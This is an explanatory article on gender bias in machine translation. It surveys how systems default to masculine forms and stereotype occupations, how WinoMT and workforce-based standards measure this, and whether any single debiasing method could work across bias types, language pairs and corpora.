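# Why no single debiasing method for machine translation is likely to work for every bias type, language pair and corpus

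## What is gender bias in machine translation, and what is a debiasing method?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Gender bias in machine translation is the systematic and unfair treatment of people by gender in a system's translations. A standard example comes from Finnish, whose pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2025 test of DeepL and Google Translate on two Finnish sentences, one about a doctor and one about a nurse, both with *hän*. The output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although the Finnish didn't indicate either person's gender.

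The historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew wide attention to the problem in 2014. She had described it to Google and several language-processing experts, who listened for about 20 minutes and answered "We can fix that!" The 2025 review covers 133 later papers, 51 of which propose a debiasing method, meaning any change to the data, model, input, decoding (the step that picks the output words) or output that is meant to reduce gender bias. Many researchers call this mitigation.

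### How a system arrives at a translation

Dedicated neural translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with human translations. An encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. A decoder then writes the translation one word or piece of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece based on the source and what it has already written. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the same sort of prediction without a separate encoder. It translates by continuing a text that begins with the instruction and the source sentence. LLMs learn mostly from text in single languages. According to *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), the prevailing hypothesis is that they learn to translate from sentence pairs that happen to occur in that text. Developers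 often add some parallel data afterwards, and LLMs have now overtaken the dedicated systems.

Both kinds follow frequent patterns, because training raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text. Suppose the Spanish for "the doctor" is masculine in 70 of every 100 training examples, and the sentence being translated doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. A well-trained model will give the masculine a probability of about 70%. If the system always outputs the most probable version, every such translation is masculine, so the output is more lopsided than the data. Roberts and colleagues found an effect of this sort in 2020. They found that beam search, a common decoding procedure that keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step, favoured the more frequent masculine pronouns, while drawing words at random according to their probabilities did not. The data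 are also lopsided to begin with. In Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament speeches, women speak only 30% of the sentences.

### One sentence in three kinds of language

How much a translation system has to decide about gender depends on the languages. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sort languages into three groups. English is a notional gender language, which marks a person's gender mainly in pronouns. In "She is a good friend", only "she" marks it. Turkish is a genderless language, which marks gender in little more than a few words for relatives and forms of address. The Turkish translation, *O iyi bir arkadaş*, doesn't show that the friend is a woman. Spanish is a grammatical gender language, in which nouns, adjectives, articles and often verbs carry gender. *Ella es una buena amiga* marks the friend's gender in four words,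 all of which change for a man (*Él es un buen amigo*).

The direction of translation matters as much as the language pair. A translation from English into Turkish loses the friend's gender. When translating from Turkish into English, the system has to choose a pronoun, though the source gives no basis for the choice. When translating into Spanish, it also has to choose the gender of the article, adjective and noun. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a set of tests for Basque, relies on this property. A single choice proves little, but a steady preference for one gender over many sentences can reveal bias.

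A source text is unambiguous if a gender cue, a word such as "she", settles the person's gender, and ambiguous if nothing does. "She is a good friend" is unambiguous, so a Spanish translation with *amigo* is wrong. The Turkish *O iyi bir arkadaş* is ambiguous, and so is the English "I am a good friend" when the target language is Spanish. An ambiguous sentence has no correct gender to recover, and either choice is defensible on its own. Human translators face the same difficulty. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and translators into five grammatical gender languages made the character either a man or a woman. Sometimes a translation can be gender-neutral, meaning that it does not express the person's gender, as in the English "They are a good friend". This is harder in Spanish, where some speakers have coined new endings for nonbinary people, as in *Elle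 es une buene amigue*.

Whether a sentence is ambiguous also depends on how much text the system processes. "I am a good friend" may follow a paragraph in which the speaker mentions being someone's sister. This surrounding text, called the textual context, can supply the gender cue missing from the sentence. Yet 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review worked with single sentences.

When the source text doesn't specify a person's gender, machine translation systems tend to use masculine forms. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured this by replacing "he" and "she" with "they" in a set of English test sentences and having three LLMs translate the result into Italian. The general-purpose Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of outputs with a detectable gender, compared with 85.6% for a version with extra training on translation data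 and 75.2% for a version further trained to follow translation instructions. All three are small models that derive from a 2023 release, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The same skew appears in *ConGA* (2026), a framework for annotating gender in translations, where both LLM-based systems tested also used masculine forms for people of ambiguous gender far more often than feminine ones.

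The other familiar pattern is stereotyping, in which the system chooses gender by social expectation, as with the Finnish doctor and nurse. Stereotyping can override a gender cue in the source text. Manna and colleagues show ChatGPT translations from September 2025 in which a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English becomes the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" becomes the masculine *il contadino*.

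### When a skew counts as bias

The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues uses Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of bias in computer systems. Under this definition, a translation model is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favor of others". One wrong pronoun is not enough, because the errors have to follow a pattern. Calling that pattern biased is also a judgement that it is unfair, so a researcher must state who is worse off and how.

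The survey uses two kinds of harm that Kate Crawford distinguished in 2017. Representational harm damages how a group is portrayed. It includes making women or non-binary people less visible in the text and attaching demeaning generalisations to them, for instance by giving women the feminine "teacher" and men the masculine "lecturer". Allocational harm is an unequal share of resources or opportunities. Here the resource is the translation service. A woman who translates her own biography and has to correct every masculine form gets a worse service than a man who can use the output unchanged.

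"Gender bias" covers several distinct problems, and no single count can measure all of these harms. Cho and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that more feminine forms in the output do not necessarily mean less bias, because the additional forms may all refer to women in stereotyped jobs such as hairdressing.

### Where a method can intervene

Between the collection of training text and the finished translation there are six main points at which someone can act.

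- Training or fine-tuning data: developers change the examples from which the model learns, either from the start or in a shorter extra round (fine-tuning), for instance with Wikipedia biographies of as many women as men.
- Internal word representations: developers alter the numbers by which the model represents a word, so that "nurse" no longer sits closer to the feminine than to the masculine.
- Tags on the input: a marker such as "F" in front of "I am a good friend" supplies the speaker's gender, and a model that saw such markers in training writes *amiga*.
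- Choice among candidate outputs: the system produces several translations, and a scoring step selects the one with the right gender.
- Rewriting: a separate component, a rewriter, turns a finished translation into its masculine, feminine or neutral version, so that *Soy un buen amigo* becomes *Soy una buena amiga*.
- Prompts: in the instruction to an LLM, a user or developer describes the wanted gender form, sometimes with a few examples.

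These methods have different requirements. Changing data or representations requires access to the model. Tagging requires outside information about the speaker, which is often missing, and guessing gender from a first name can introduce bias of its own. A rewriter can edit the output of any translation system, including a commercial one that outsiders can't alter, but someone has to build it for the target language. To build one for Arabic, Habash and colleagues needed a large hand-made collection of sentences in both genders.

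Another debiasing method is to choose among candidate translations. In 2020 Saunders and Byrne took a finished translation, listed every inflected variant of its gender-marked words, and had another model score the resulting sentences. They had fine-tuned this scoring model on a tiny gender-balanced set of sentences about occupations. It handled gender better than the original system but translated worse overall, so they used it only to choose among versions of the original system's output. Current LLM systems already generate and select candidates to improve general quality. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have LLMs produce a pool of candidate translations for each passage and compare them in pairs, with a vote deciding the winner. Their selection has no gender criterion, though a developer could add one.

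### WinoMT and its three scores

WinoMT is the test researchers have used most widely to check whether debiasing methods work. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combining two existing English test sets into 3,888 sentences that follow fixed patterns. Each sentence names two people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation," the word "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora* rather than *el doctor*.

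The test runs automatically and needs no human translation for comparison. After the system translates the sentences, one program finds the words in the translation that correspond to "the doctor", and another identifies their gender from their form. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples, and the automatic gender labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average. Two human annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

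Half of the gendered sentences are pro-stereotypical, with a cue that agrees with the occupational stereotype (a nurse who is "she"). The other half are anti-stereotypical, with a cue that clashes with it (a nurse who is "he"). The stereotypes come from US Department of Labor employment statistics. Stanovsky and colleagues compute three scores:

- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation has the right gender.
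- The masculine-feminine gap is the F1 score for masculine people minus the F1 score for feminine people.
- The pro-/anti-stereotypical gap is the F1 score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the F1 score on anti-stereotypical ones.

F1 combines precision and recall. For the masculine, precision is the share of masculine outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of masculine people translated as masculine. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. An invented set of results for 40 sentences shows the arithmetic.

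| Cue and occupation | Set | Sentences | Masculine output | Feminine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he", doctor | pro-stereotypical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "she", nurse | pro-stereotypical | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| "he", nurse | anti-stereotypical | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| "she", doctor | anti-stereotypical | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The right outputs number 10 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 24, so accuracy is 24/40, or 60%.

Sixteen of the 28 masculine outputs are correct (precision 57.1%), and 16 of the 20 men are translated as masculine (recall 80%), so the masculine F1 is 66.7. Eight of the 12 feminine outputs are correct (precision 66.7%), and 8 of the 20 women are translated as feminine (recall 40%), so the feminine F1 is 50.0. The gap between the two F1 scores is 16.7 points.

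Calculating the stereotype gap takes one more step because the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets each contain both genders. A natural way to get one figure per set is to average its masculine and feminine F1 scores, although the 2019 paper does not spell this out. The pro-stereotypical scores are 83.3 and 75.0, which average 79.2. The anti-stereotypical scores are 50.0 and 25.0, which average 37.5. The gap is 41.7 points.

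Reading one of these scores without the others can mislead badly. On the same 40 sentences, a system that makes everybody masculine would have an accuracy of 50% and a masculine-feminine gap of 66.7, but a stereotype gap of zero, because it fails equally on female nurses and female doctors. A system that ignores the pronoun and makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its masculine-feminine gap would be zero and its stereotype gap 100.

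Real systems have come near this second case. In the 2019 results, Microsoft Translator from English into German had an accuracy of 74.1%, the highest of any commercial system and language in the study. Its masculine-feminine gap was 0.0, but its stereotype gap was 30.2.

Those systems are now outdated, but small translation LLMs still show the same pattern. In 2026 tests by Manna and colleagues, the instruction-trained model got 58.6% of WinoMT right from English into Italian, with 75.9% accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences and 49.7% on anti-stereotypical ones. An older dedicated system, mBART, reached 60.9% overall. Part of the LLM's shortfall may come from the measurement, because the program could detect no gender in 12.8% of its outputs and the WinoMT procedure scores these as errors.

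### General quality: BLEU and COMET

A debiasing method can also damage a translation in ways that WinoMT does not detect, so researchers usually report a general quality score as well. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation and penalizes output that is too short. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced COMET, a trained model that predicts human quality ratings from the source, the translation and a reference.

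Neither score can replace a gender test. Translating *la doctora* as *el doctor* changes only two words in a twenty-word sentence, and BLEU penalizes this no more than any other two-word difference. If the reference translations overrepresent men as much as the training data does, a system can even score higher by defaulting to the masculine.

The evidence for replacing COMET-type metrics with LLM judges is mixed. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, uses an LLM judge on the ground that COMET-type metrics no longer track human ratings well. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges were best at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages. Specially built test sets in the same shared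 task also exposed systematic gender bias in the automatic evaluators, so a researcher who replaces COMET with a newer judge still needs a separate check on gender.

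## What exactly does the claim say?

The claim that no single debiasing method will work for everything comes from one paragraph by Savoldi and colleagues. In 2021 they reviewed the methods proposed up to then and concluded that there was "no conclusive state-of-the-art method for mitigating bias". The paragraph's argument has the following steps.

1. Existing methods tend to deal with one part of the problem each, and none is clearly the best. Nobody had yet explored whether several of them could work together inside one system.
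2. "Gender bias" is an umbrella term for many undesirable phenomena.
3. These phenomena differ with how researchers conceive of bias, which languages are involved and what kind of corpus (text collection) they use.
4. A "one-size-fits-all solution" is therefore unlikely to handle all of them.
5. So generalisation and scalability "should not be the only criteria" for valuing a method, and researchers should make room for "openly context-aware interventions".

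Conceptions of bias, languages and corpora are given as examples, not as a complete list. "Context-aware" here means designed for a stated kind of bias, language pair and use. Translation researchers more often use the term for a model that reads the surrounding sentences.

The advice about valuing methods does not follow from the forecast alone, because someone could agree that a universal method is unlikely and still rank methods purely by how widely they work. The advice also needs the premise that a method which solves one well-defined problem is worth having even if it works nowhere else. Savoldi and colleagues object to generality as the only criterion, and their argument does not imply that it is a bad one.

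An earlier version of the idea was about languages. In December 2018 Google announced that Google Translate would offer both a masculine and a feminine translation for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for gender-neutral phrases from Turkish into English. The change did not cover whole sentences into French and Spanish, so "I am a nurse" would still come out feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine. Eva Vanmassenhove, then a doctoral student at Dublin City University and later a co-author of the 2025 review, told Slator, a language-industry news site, that "there won't be one solution that fits all", because languages express gender in different ways.

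### How strong is the claim?

"No single method works for everything" can mean three things:

- No existing method generalises. This is a statement about the record so far, and one good counterexample would refute it.
- No method is likely to generalise. This is a forecast. Past failures make it more credible, and so do reasons to expect more of them.
- No method can generalise. This is a claim of impossibility. It would take an argument from principle, because no number of failed methods rules out a better one.

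Savoldi and colleagues make both the claim about the record and the forecast, and they word both cautiously. They write that methods "tend to respond to specific aspects of the problem", and they use the word "unlikely" in the forecast but do not say anywhere in the paragraph that a general method is impossible.

The 2025 review comes closer to saying so. In the discussion section, Savoldi and colleagues write that "arguably no single, definitive technical intervention is likely" to address the issues that bias raises, which is the 2021 forecast with an extra hedge. In the conclusion they write, without hedging, that bias "cannot be resolved with a single, definitive technical fix". But this sentence is about bias as a sociotechnical problem, one that arises from social inequality as well as from software. For example, some languages still lack feminine nouns for prestigious occupations,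 and institutions sometimes resist gender-neutral wording. Researchers also don't agree on what an unbiased system would be. A method could reduce every kind of bias measured so far, in every language, without changing any of this. That would disprove the 2021 forecast about methods but not the 2025 conclusion.

### Different problems call for different outputs

One of the two reasons for the forecast is conceptual. If the problems grouped together as bias call for different outputs, a rule that is right for one can be wrong for another. For example, a Spanish translation of "She is a good friend" should always use *amiga*, while a system might reasonably offer both the masculine and feminine forms for the ambiguous "I am a good friend". Training a system to use the two forms equally often is a defensible treatment of "I am a good friend", but if the system also does this for "She is a good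 friend", half of those translations will be wrong.

People sometimes disagree on the right output even for a single sentence, and then no fixed output can suit everybody. The 2025 review mentions a survey by Lauscher and colleagues, who asked how translators should handle English neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe") and got conflicting answers.

This argument shows that no single output rule is enough, but it is less clear that it counts against a single *method*. A single multilingual translation model already produces different outputs for different target languages. A debiasing method could likewise check whether the source contains a gender cue and act accordingly, or take the user's preference as an input. Google's 2018 system for Turkish into English worked roughly like this. One learned component identified the gender-neutral sentences, the translation model produced a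 masculine and a feminine version, and a filter removed bad candidates.

A bundle of special-purpose parts is best counted as a single general method only if it can handle a new kind of bias, language pair or corpus without anyone building a new part for it. If any bundle counted, the claim would be easy to defeat, because a developer can always add a part. On the stricter reading, the conceptual support implies that a general method is harder to build, since it has to identify which problem it is facing, but not that one is impossible.

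### What researchers tested the methods on

The other support is inductive. Researchers have proposed many methods, and none has turned out to be general. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues lists eleven papers that cover eight approaches, and gives each paper's test data and the harms its method is meant to reduce. These harms are stereotyping, under-representation (too few feminine or non-binary forms) and unequal quality of service. The papers are grouped by test data below.

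| Test data | Approaches | Papers | Harms the methods address |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT, in one case an expanded version | gender tags on single words; adding the preceding sentence; fine-tuning on gender-balanced biographies; re-scoring candidate translations | 5 | under-representation, stereotyping |
| English-Spanish template sentences about occupations | debiased word representations | 1 | under-representation |
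| Natural text: parliamentary speeches, subtitles | gender tags on whole sentences; a short added phrase such as "she said to them"; rewriting the output in the other gender | 5 | under-representation, unequal quality of service |

The eleven papers divide much more sharply by the harm they address than by benchmark, since five of them share WinoMT. All five WinoMT papers address stereotyping but not quality of service, while the five papers on natural text address quality of service but not stereotyping. No paper covers all three harms. Only one goes beyond masculine and feminine forms, and its results on neutral translation were inconclusive.

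The test sets produce part of this pattern. Natural test sets treat all gender-marked words alike, so a researcher who uses them can't tell whether a system is stereotyping. WinoMT can show stereotyping, but a system can overfit to its few sentence patterns. Rudinger and colleagues, who wrote one of the two English test sets inside WinoMT, warned in 2018 that such sets can reveal gender bias but cannot prove that there is none. Savoldi and colleagues similarly regard all such tests as proxies for what researchers want to measure.

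Eleven papers is a small sample. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues was more systematic. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of peer-reviewed research on language processing, for papers whose title or abstract contained a translation term and either "gender" or "bias". The search, last run on 11 December 2024, returned 308 papers. They discarded 175 by hand, some because "bias" had an unrelated technical meaning, and kept 133. Two of them then read half of these each, recorded the same 11 items of information about every paper, and discussed the doubtful cases.

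The 51 papers that propose a debiasing method make up 38% of the total, although the review calls this "nearly half". It counts 36 papers by type: ten train a model on specially prepared data, nine fine-tune one, seven intervene during translation when the wanted gender is already known, and ten use a rewriter. It has no separate counts for methods that alter word representations or prompt an LLM. Under the heading "Many mitigation proposals but no clear winner", the review gives the same explanation as in 2021, that researchers tested each approach on a benchmark focused on one problem or intended it for only a few languages.

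The reviewed research is also narrow. English-German appears in 58 papers, English-French in 47 and English-Spanish in 46, while every pair outside the 25 most common appears once or twice. Most of the papers work with single sentences, and 105 treat gender as binary. Dedicated neural systems appear in 119 papers and LLMs in only 22. The finding of "no clear winner" therefore applies mostly to dedicated neural systems, which LLMs have since overtaken. The review does not cover unpublished company work or anything after 2024.

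Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) came to a similar view of the literature in *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, which examined 34 papers with a focus on African and European languages. German and Spanish each appear in 14 of the papers, while Amharic, Somali and Hausa appear in none. Many of the studies deal with a single linguistic feature or type of bias, such as adjective endings in Icelandic, and the two researchers think this makes the results hard to generalise. Their agreement with Savoldi and colleagues is weaker evidence because seven of the eleven papers in the 2021 list are also among their 34. They also draw a different conclusion, that researchers should fill the gap by trying the same techniques on more languages.

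### Untested is not the same as failed

That difference points to the main weakness of the inductive support. A method that nobody has tried on a second language or a second kind of bias has not failed there. If developers tested a method only on WinoMT, the published record would look the same whether the method would work well on film subtitles or ruin them. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and narrow testing is about equally probable whether or not a method generalises, because researchers use the test sets that exist for the languages they work on. So the counts establish that no method *has been shown* to generalise, which is weaker than the claim that no existing method does and gives the forecast very little support.

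Some methods clearly don't generalise, even without a test. A rewriter that turns masculine Arabic into feminine Arabic can't edit Spanish, so it doesn't generalise in the sense used here, which requires a method to keep working without being rebuilt. The procedure for building it may still work for other languages.

A few cases where a method fell short outside its original problem are better inductive evidence about the claim than a hundred papers that each used one benchmark. In the 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues report that fine-tuning on gender-balanced biographies produced more feminine forms but did less well on anti-stereotypical sentences, and that gender tags on single words caused problems in sentences about two people because they pushed both towards the same gender. Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, found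 that models that take in surrounding text translated feminine terms more accurately but could keep or even amplify bias. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, found that a method for debiasing word representations had independent effects on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and that these effects varied with the target language.

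### What would count against the claim

Taken literally, the claim is almost too easy to defend, because a method that failed in just one of the world's thousands of languages would not work for every language pair. A fair test has to specify in advance which bias types, language pairs and corpora it covers. It could, for instance, include three kinds of bias (ignoring a gender cue, defaulting to the masculine when there is no cue, and failing to produce neutral wording on request), four language pairs with different gender systems, and both template and natural test sets, for a total of 24 combinations. At least some of the languages and corpora should be ones that the developers never used. To pass, the same unchanged method would have to reduce bias in all 24 combinations, compared with the same system without it, and leave general translation quality intact.

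A method that passed would refute both the claim of impossibility and the statement about the record, at least within that range, and would make the forecast look badly wrong. A tougher standard would require the general method to match the best special-purpose method in each combination. Savoldi and colleagues don't set a threshold, so a critic and a defender could disagree about whether a modest but universal improvement "tackles" the problems.

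Suppose, for illustration, that a good method has a 90% chance of working in any one of the 24 combinations. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works in all of them is 0.9^24, or about 8%. If the outcomes depend on one shared cause, so that the method tends to work everywhere or nowhere, the chance could be close to 90%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the different kinds of bias have a common source that one intervention can address.

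There is some evidence that a single intervention can partly reduce two different kinds of bias. In the English-to-Italian tests by Manna and colleagues, further training on translation instructions improved small LLMs' use of gender cues and weakened their preference for the masculine. If the same result held in several unrelated languages and on natural text, it would be a serious problem for the claim.

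## How many different problems does "gender bias" cover?

Whether one method could reduce every kind of gender bias depends partly on how many kinds there are, which researchers have often left open. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on social bias in language technology and classifies each by the harm that motivated it and by the harm its technique measured or reduced. In 23 papers the motivation was vague or missing, and in others it didn't match the technique. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of jobs, credit or other resources as a motivation, but only four papers proposed a technique to address it.

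Even researchers working on the same task can mean different things by "bias". Blodgett and colleagues contrast two papers on machine translation. Stanovsky and colleagues, who built WinoMT, were concerned that models learn stereotypes irrelevant to the task from their training data. Cho and colleagues, who studied translation from Korean, objected to systems picking "he" or "she" for a gender-neutral pronoun because certain words often occur together, which they thought could offend users who expect fairer treatment. One can count errors on WinoMT because its sentences have right answers, unlike Cho's.

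Of the 108 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues that explicitly discuss gender bias, 58 consider its potential to harm disadvantaged groups, while the other 50 still treat it as a purely technical or cross-linguistic matter.

### Eight problems under one name

The literature describes at least eight problems. The Spanish outputs in the table below are invented examples, and the 2025 review recorded the two German outputs in August 2024.

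| Problem | Source | Typical bad output | Good output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine default | "The professor helped the kid" | *El profesor ayudó al niño*, with masculine forms in nearly every similar sentence | Either gender, with no steady preference for the masculine |
| Stereotyping | "A doctor and a nurse enter a bar" | *Un médico y una enfermera entran en un bar* | Genders that do not follow the stereotype of the job |
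| Ignoring a gender cue | Italian *un ballerino sexy* (a male dancer) | German *eine sexy Tänzerin* (a female dancer) | *ein sexy Tänzer* |
| Misgendering the speaker | "I am tired", written by a woman | Italian *Sono stanco* | *Sono stanca* |
| Changing the writer's style | A young woman's product review in German | English with the right content that sounds like an older man | The same content in a style that still fits her |
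| No forms for non-binary people | "Xe is a good friend" | *Él es un buen amigo* | *Elle es une buene amigue*, if the friend uses these forms |
| Assumptions about couples | "The girl met with her partner" | German *ihrem Partner* (a male partner) every time | Both versions, or wording that leaves the partner's gender open |
| Worse service for women | A woman's biography | Masculine forms that she has to correct | A draft that needs no more correction than a man's |

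The first two rows are easy to confuse because both often produce the same output, such as a masculine doctor. They differ for a nurse, whom a masculine default would make a man and a stereotype would make a woman. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having six systems translate 9,805 English texts into French and Greek. The texts covered 436 occupations and did not indicate the worker's gender. Stereotypically masculine workers such as miners came out masculine, but so did visual artists and high school teachers, whom people tend to see as neutral. Only a small group, including nurses and midwives, came out mostly feminine. So the systems seem to use the masculine unless a strong feminine stereotype overrides it.

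The type of bias can also depend on facts about the world. In a companion paper on labour statistics, the same research group (Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Gender bias in machine learning*) classes a masculine plumber and a masculine doctor as different types of bias, although the grammatical choice is identical. They class the masculine plumber as under-representation, because very few plumbers are women and text shares this skew with the workforce. They class the masculine doctor as stereotyping, because women now outnumber men among doctors in Europe and the skew exists mainly in text.

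Mistranslating the dancer's gender is a different kind of failure, since the Italian noun already shows that he is a man. DeepL and Google Translate translated the dancer as a woman, while ChatGPT and Gemini Advanced gave the correct gender. But Manna and colleagues point out that a correct output doesn't prove that a system used this cue, because a stereotype can lead to the same gender.

"I am tired" contains no cue to the speaker's gender, so the system has to learn it from elsewhere. A system that translates speech could guess from the speaker's pitch, but the 2025 review warns that this reduces gender to two categories and ties them to physical traits.

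Missing forms are another kind of problem. According to the review, Amazon Translate, Bing, Google Translate and DeepL could not translate neopronouns. This is partly because models split words into pieces before translating. Words that are rare in the training data, including neopronouns and some feminine forms, are split into more pieces, which makes performance worse. Balancing the ratio of "he" to "she" in the data would not help models translate "xe".

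### Sounding older and more male

A translation can get every gendered word right and still change how its writer comes across. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) tested this with Trustpilot customer reviews whose writers had given their age and gender. The sample had about 400 reviews in each of five languages, with writers' ages matched to the national population. Half of the writers were women (48% in the Italian sample). Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the Dutch, French, German and Italian reviews into English, and the English reviews into the other four languages.

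The researchers trained a simple classifier for each language on about 5,000 other reviews to guess a writer's gender from short sequences of letters. The German classifier attributed 48% of the original German reviews to women, close to the true 50%. The English classifier attributed only 35% of the Bing and DeepL translations of those reviews to women, and 37% of the Google translations. Italian reviews shifted about as much with Google and DeepL. Dutch reviews shifted less and French ones hardly at all. English reviews sounded more male when translated into Dutch and Italian, but the German classifier attributed 58% or 59% of the German translations to women. Translations into English also made writers seem older, mainly because the age classifier placed too many of them in their fifties.

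These classifiers are weak, with F1 scores for gender between 0.62 and 0.66, where guessing would give about 0.5. They were also trained on original reviews, so part of the shift may come from features of translated text unrelated to gender. But the English classifier attributed 49% of the untranslated English reviews to women, so it was not simply biased towards men. The systems in this test date from 2020, and current LLMs may behave differently. This would still be a separate problem, since a method that corrects pronouns and noun endings doesn't change sentence rhythm or word choice.

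### Couples, and the cost of corrections

The test for assumptions about couples is very small. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT (then running GPT-4) and Gemini Advanced translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. All 12 translations of the first sentence made the girl's partner a man. Ten translations of the second sentence also made the boy's partner a man, while two, both from Google Translate, made the partner a woman.

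The review calls the girl's results heteronormative, meaning that the systems pair people of different genders, and suggests that the masculine default overrides this tendency for the boy. But a system with a masculine default and no assumption about couples would also give the girl a male partner every time. Only the two female partners from Google Translate are evidence of something beyond the default. Two sentences are too few to show how common heteronormative bias is, but they illustrate that one has to vary the rest of the sentence to tell it apart from a masculine default.

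Worse service for women is mostly a consequence of the other problems, but it belongs on the list because it is measured separately, by the time and money users spend on corrections. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured both in a study with human participants. Two systems with the same number of gender errors could take different amounts of time and money to correct if one makes its errors in the texts people most need to correct.

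### Comparing translations with the workforce

Some of the eight problems have an obvious standard for judging a translation. The dancer example can be checked against the source sentence, and the product review against the writer's original style. For ambiguous sentences, researchers compare the gender proportions across many translations with a standard, but they disagree about what that standard should be.

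Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, judged Google Translate against US employment figures. They put 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into sentences of the form "He/she is an engineer" in 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, then used Google Translate to translate them into English in April 2018. They did not require the pronouns to split 50:50, but held that a translation tool should not exaggerate the share of men in a job.

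Google Translate broke this rule. It used a feminine pronoun in 11.76% of the translations, a masculine one in 58.93% and a neutral one in 15.94%. The researchers couldn't extract a pronoun from the rest. Women's share of the jobs, averaged over occupations, was 35.94%. This is not quite comparable with the 11.76%, which is a share of all translations, including those with no gendered pronoun. Among translations that used "he" or "she", the feminine share was 11.76 / (11.76 + 58.93), or 16.6%, still less than half of women's share of the jobs. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 71.6% of the translations were masculine and 4.2% feminine.

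The same paper also proposes that translation tools could aim to keep a text gender-neutral where the target language allows it, as English does. This second standard can reverse the verdict. From Basque, only 0.4% of the translations had a feminine pronoun, the lowest figure except for Japanese, but 58.6% had a neutral one, by far the highest. Basque is therefore among the worst results by the share of feminine pronouns and the best by neutrality. (The translations were also hard to analyse, with no detectable pronoun in over a third of them.)

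Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, asked which society's workforce should be the standard for measuring bias. They translated sentences of the form *ő egy orvos* ("he/she is a doctor") from Hungarian into English for 742 occupations, again with Google Translate. They compared the pronouns with three standards: the 2011 Hungarian census, US employment figures from the same year, and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarian adults rated 100 of the occupations from very masculine to very feminine, with 200 people rating each one.

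Farkas and Németh also rejected a 50:50 split as the benchmark. They defined bias as the amplification of differences that already exist in the workforce, and described two ideal translators. One chooses pronouns at random in proportion to the workforce, so a job in which 60% of workers are women gets "she" 60% of the time. The other always gives the same answer for the same sentence, as Google Translate did, and chooses the majority gender. For this job it writes "she" every time and gets 40 error points for the 40% of workers who are men. That is the lowest error such a system can achieve. A system that writes "he" gets 60 points. The bias score is

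(system's error − lowest possible error) / lowest possible error,

which here is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. A system that always chooses the majority gender scores zero.

Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun for 35% of occupations when judged against the Hungarian census. It was wrong for 67% of the occupations in which women are the majority and 14% of those in which men are. Against US figures it was wrong for 44%, but those figures covered fewer occupational categories, so the difference may not be due to the countries alone. The fairest comparison is on the 100 occupations in the survey, where the system was wrong for 30% by the census but 20% by the survey, so its choices were closer to what people think about jobs than to who does them. Only 20% of respondents said they had based their ratings on the actual proportions of men and women.

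Sometimes there is no standard for measuring bias. When Farkas and Németh added "very bad" before the occupation, the share of "she" in the translations fell from 21% to 9%. They could describe this change but not score it, because nobody knows the gender split among people who are very bad at a given job.

### One hundred doctors

Suppose a system has to translate 100 English sentences into Spanish, such as "The doctor will see you now", each about a different doctor of unspecified gender. In the readers' country, 60% of doctors are men. There are five plausible targets for how the system handles gender.

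- Equal shares requires *el doctor* in 50 sentences and *la doctora* in 50.
- Workforce shares requires 60 masculine and 40 feminine translations.
- The majority rule of Farkas and Németh requires 100 masculine translations.
- Neutral wording requires no masculine or feminine doctor at all. *Ya puede pasar a consulta* ("You can go in for your appointment now") manages this, but no longer mentions the doctor.
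- Showing both forms requires a masculine and a feminine version of every sentence, 200 translations in total.

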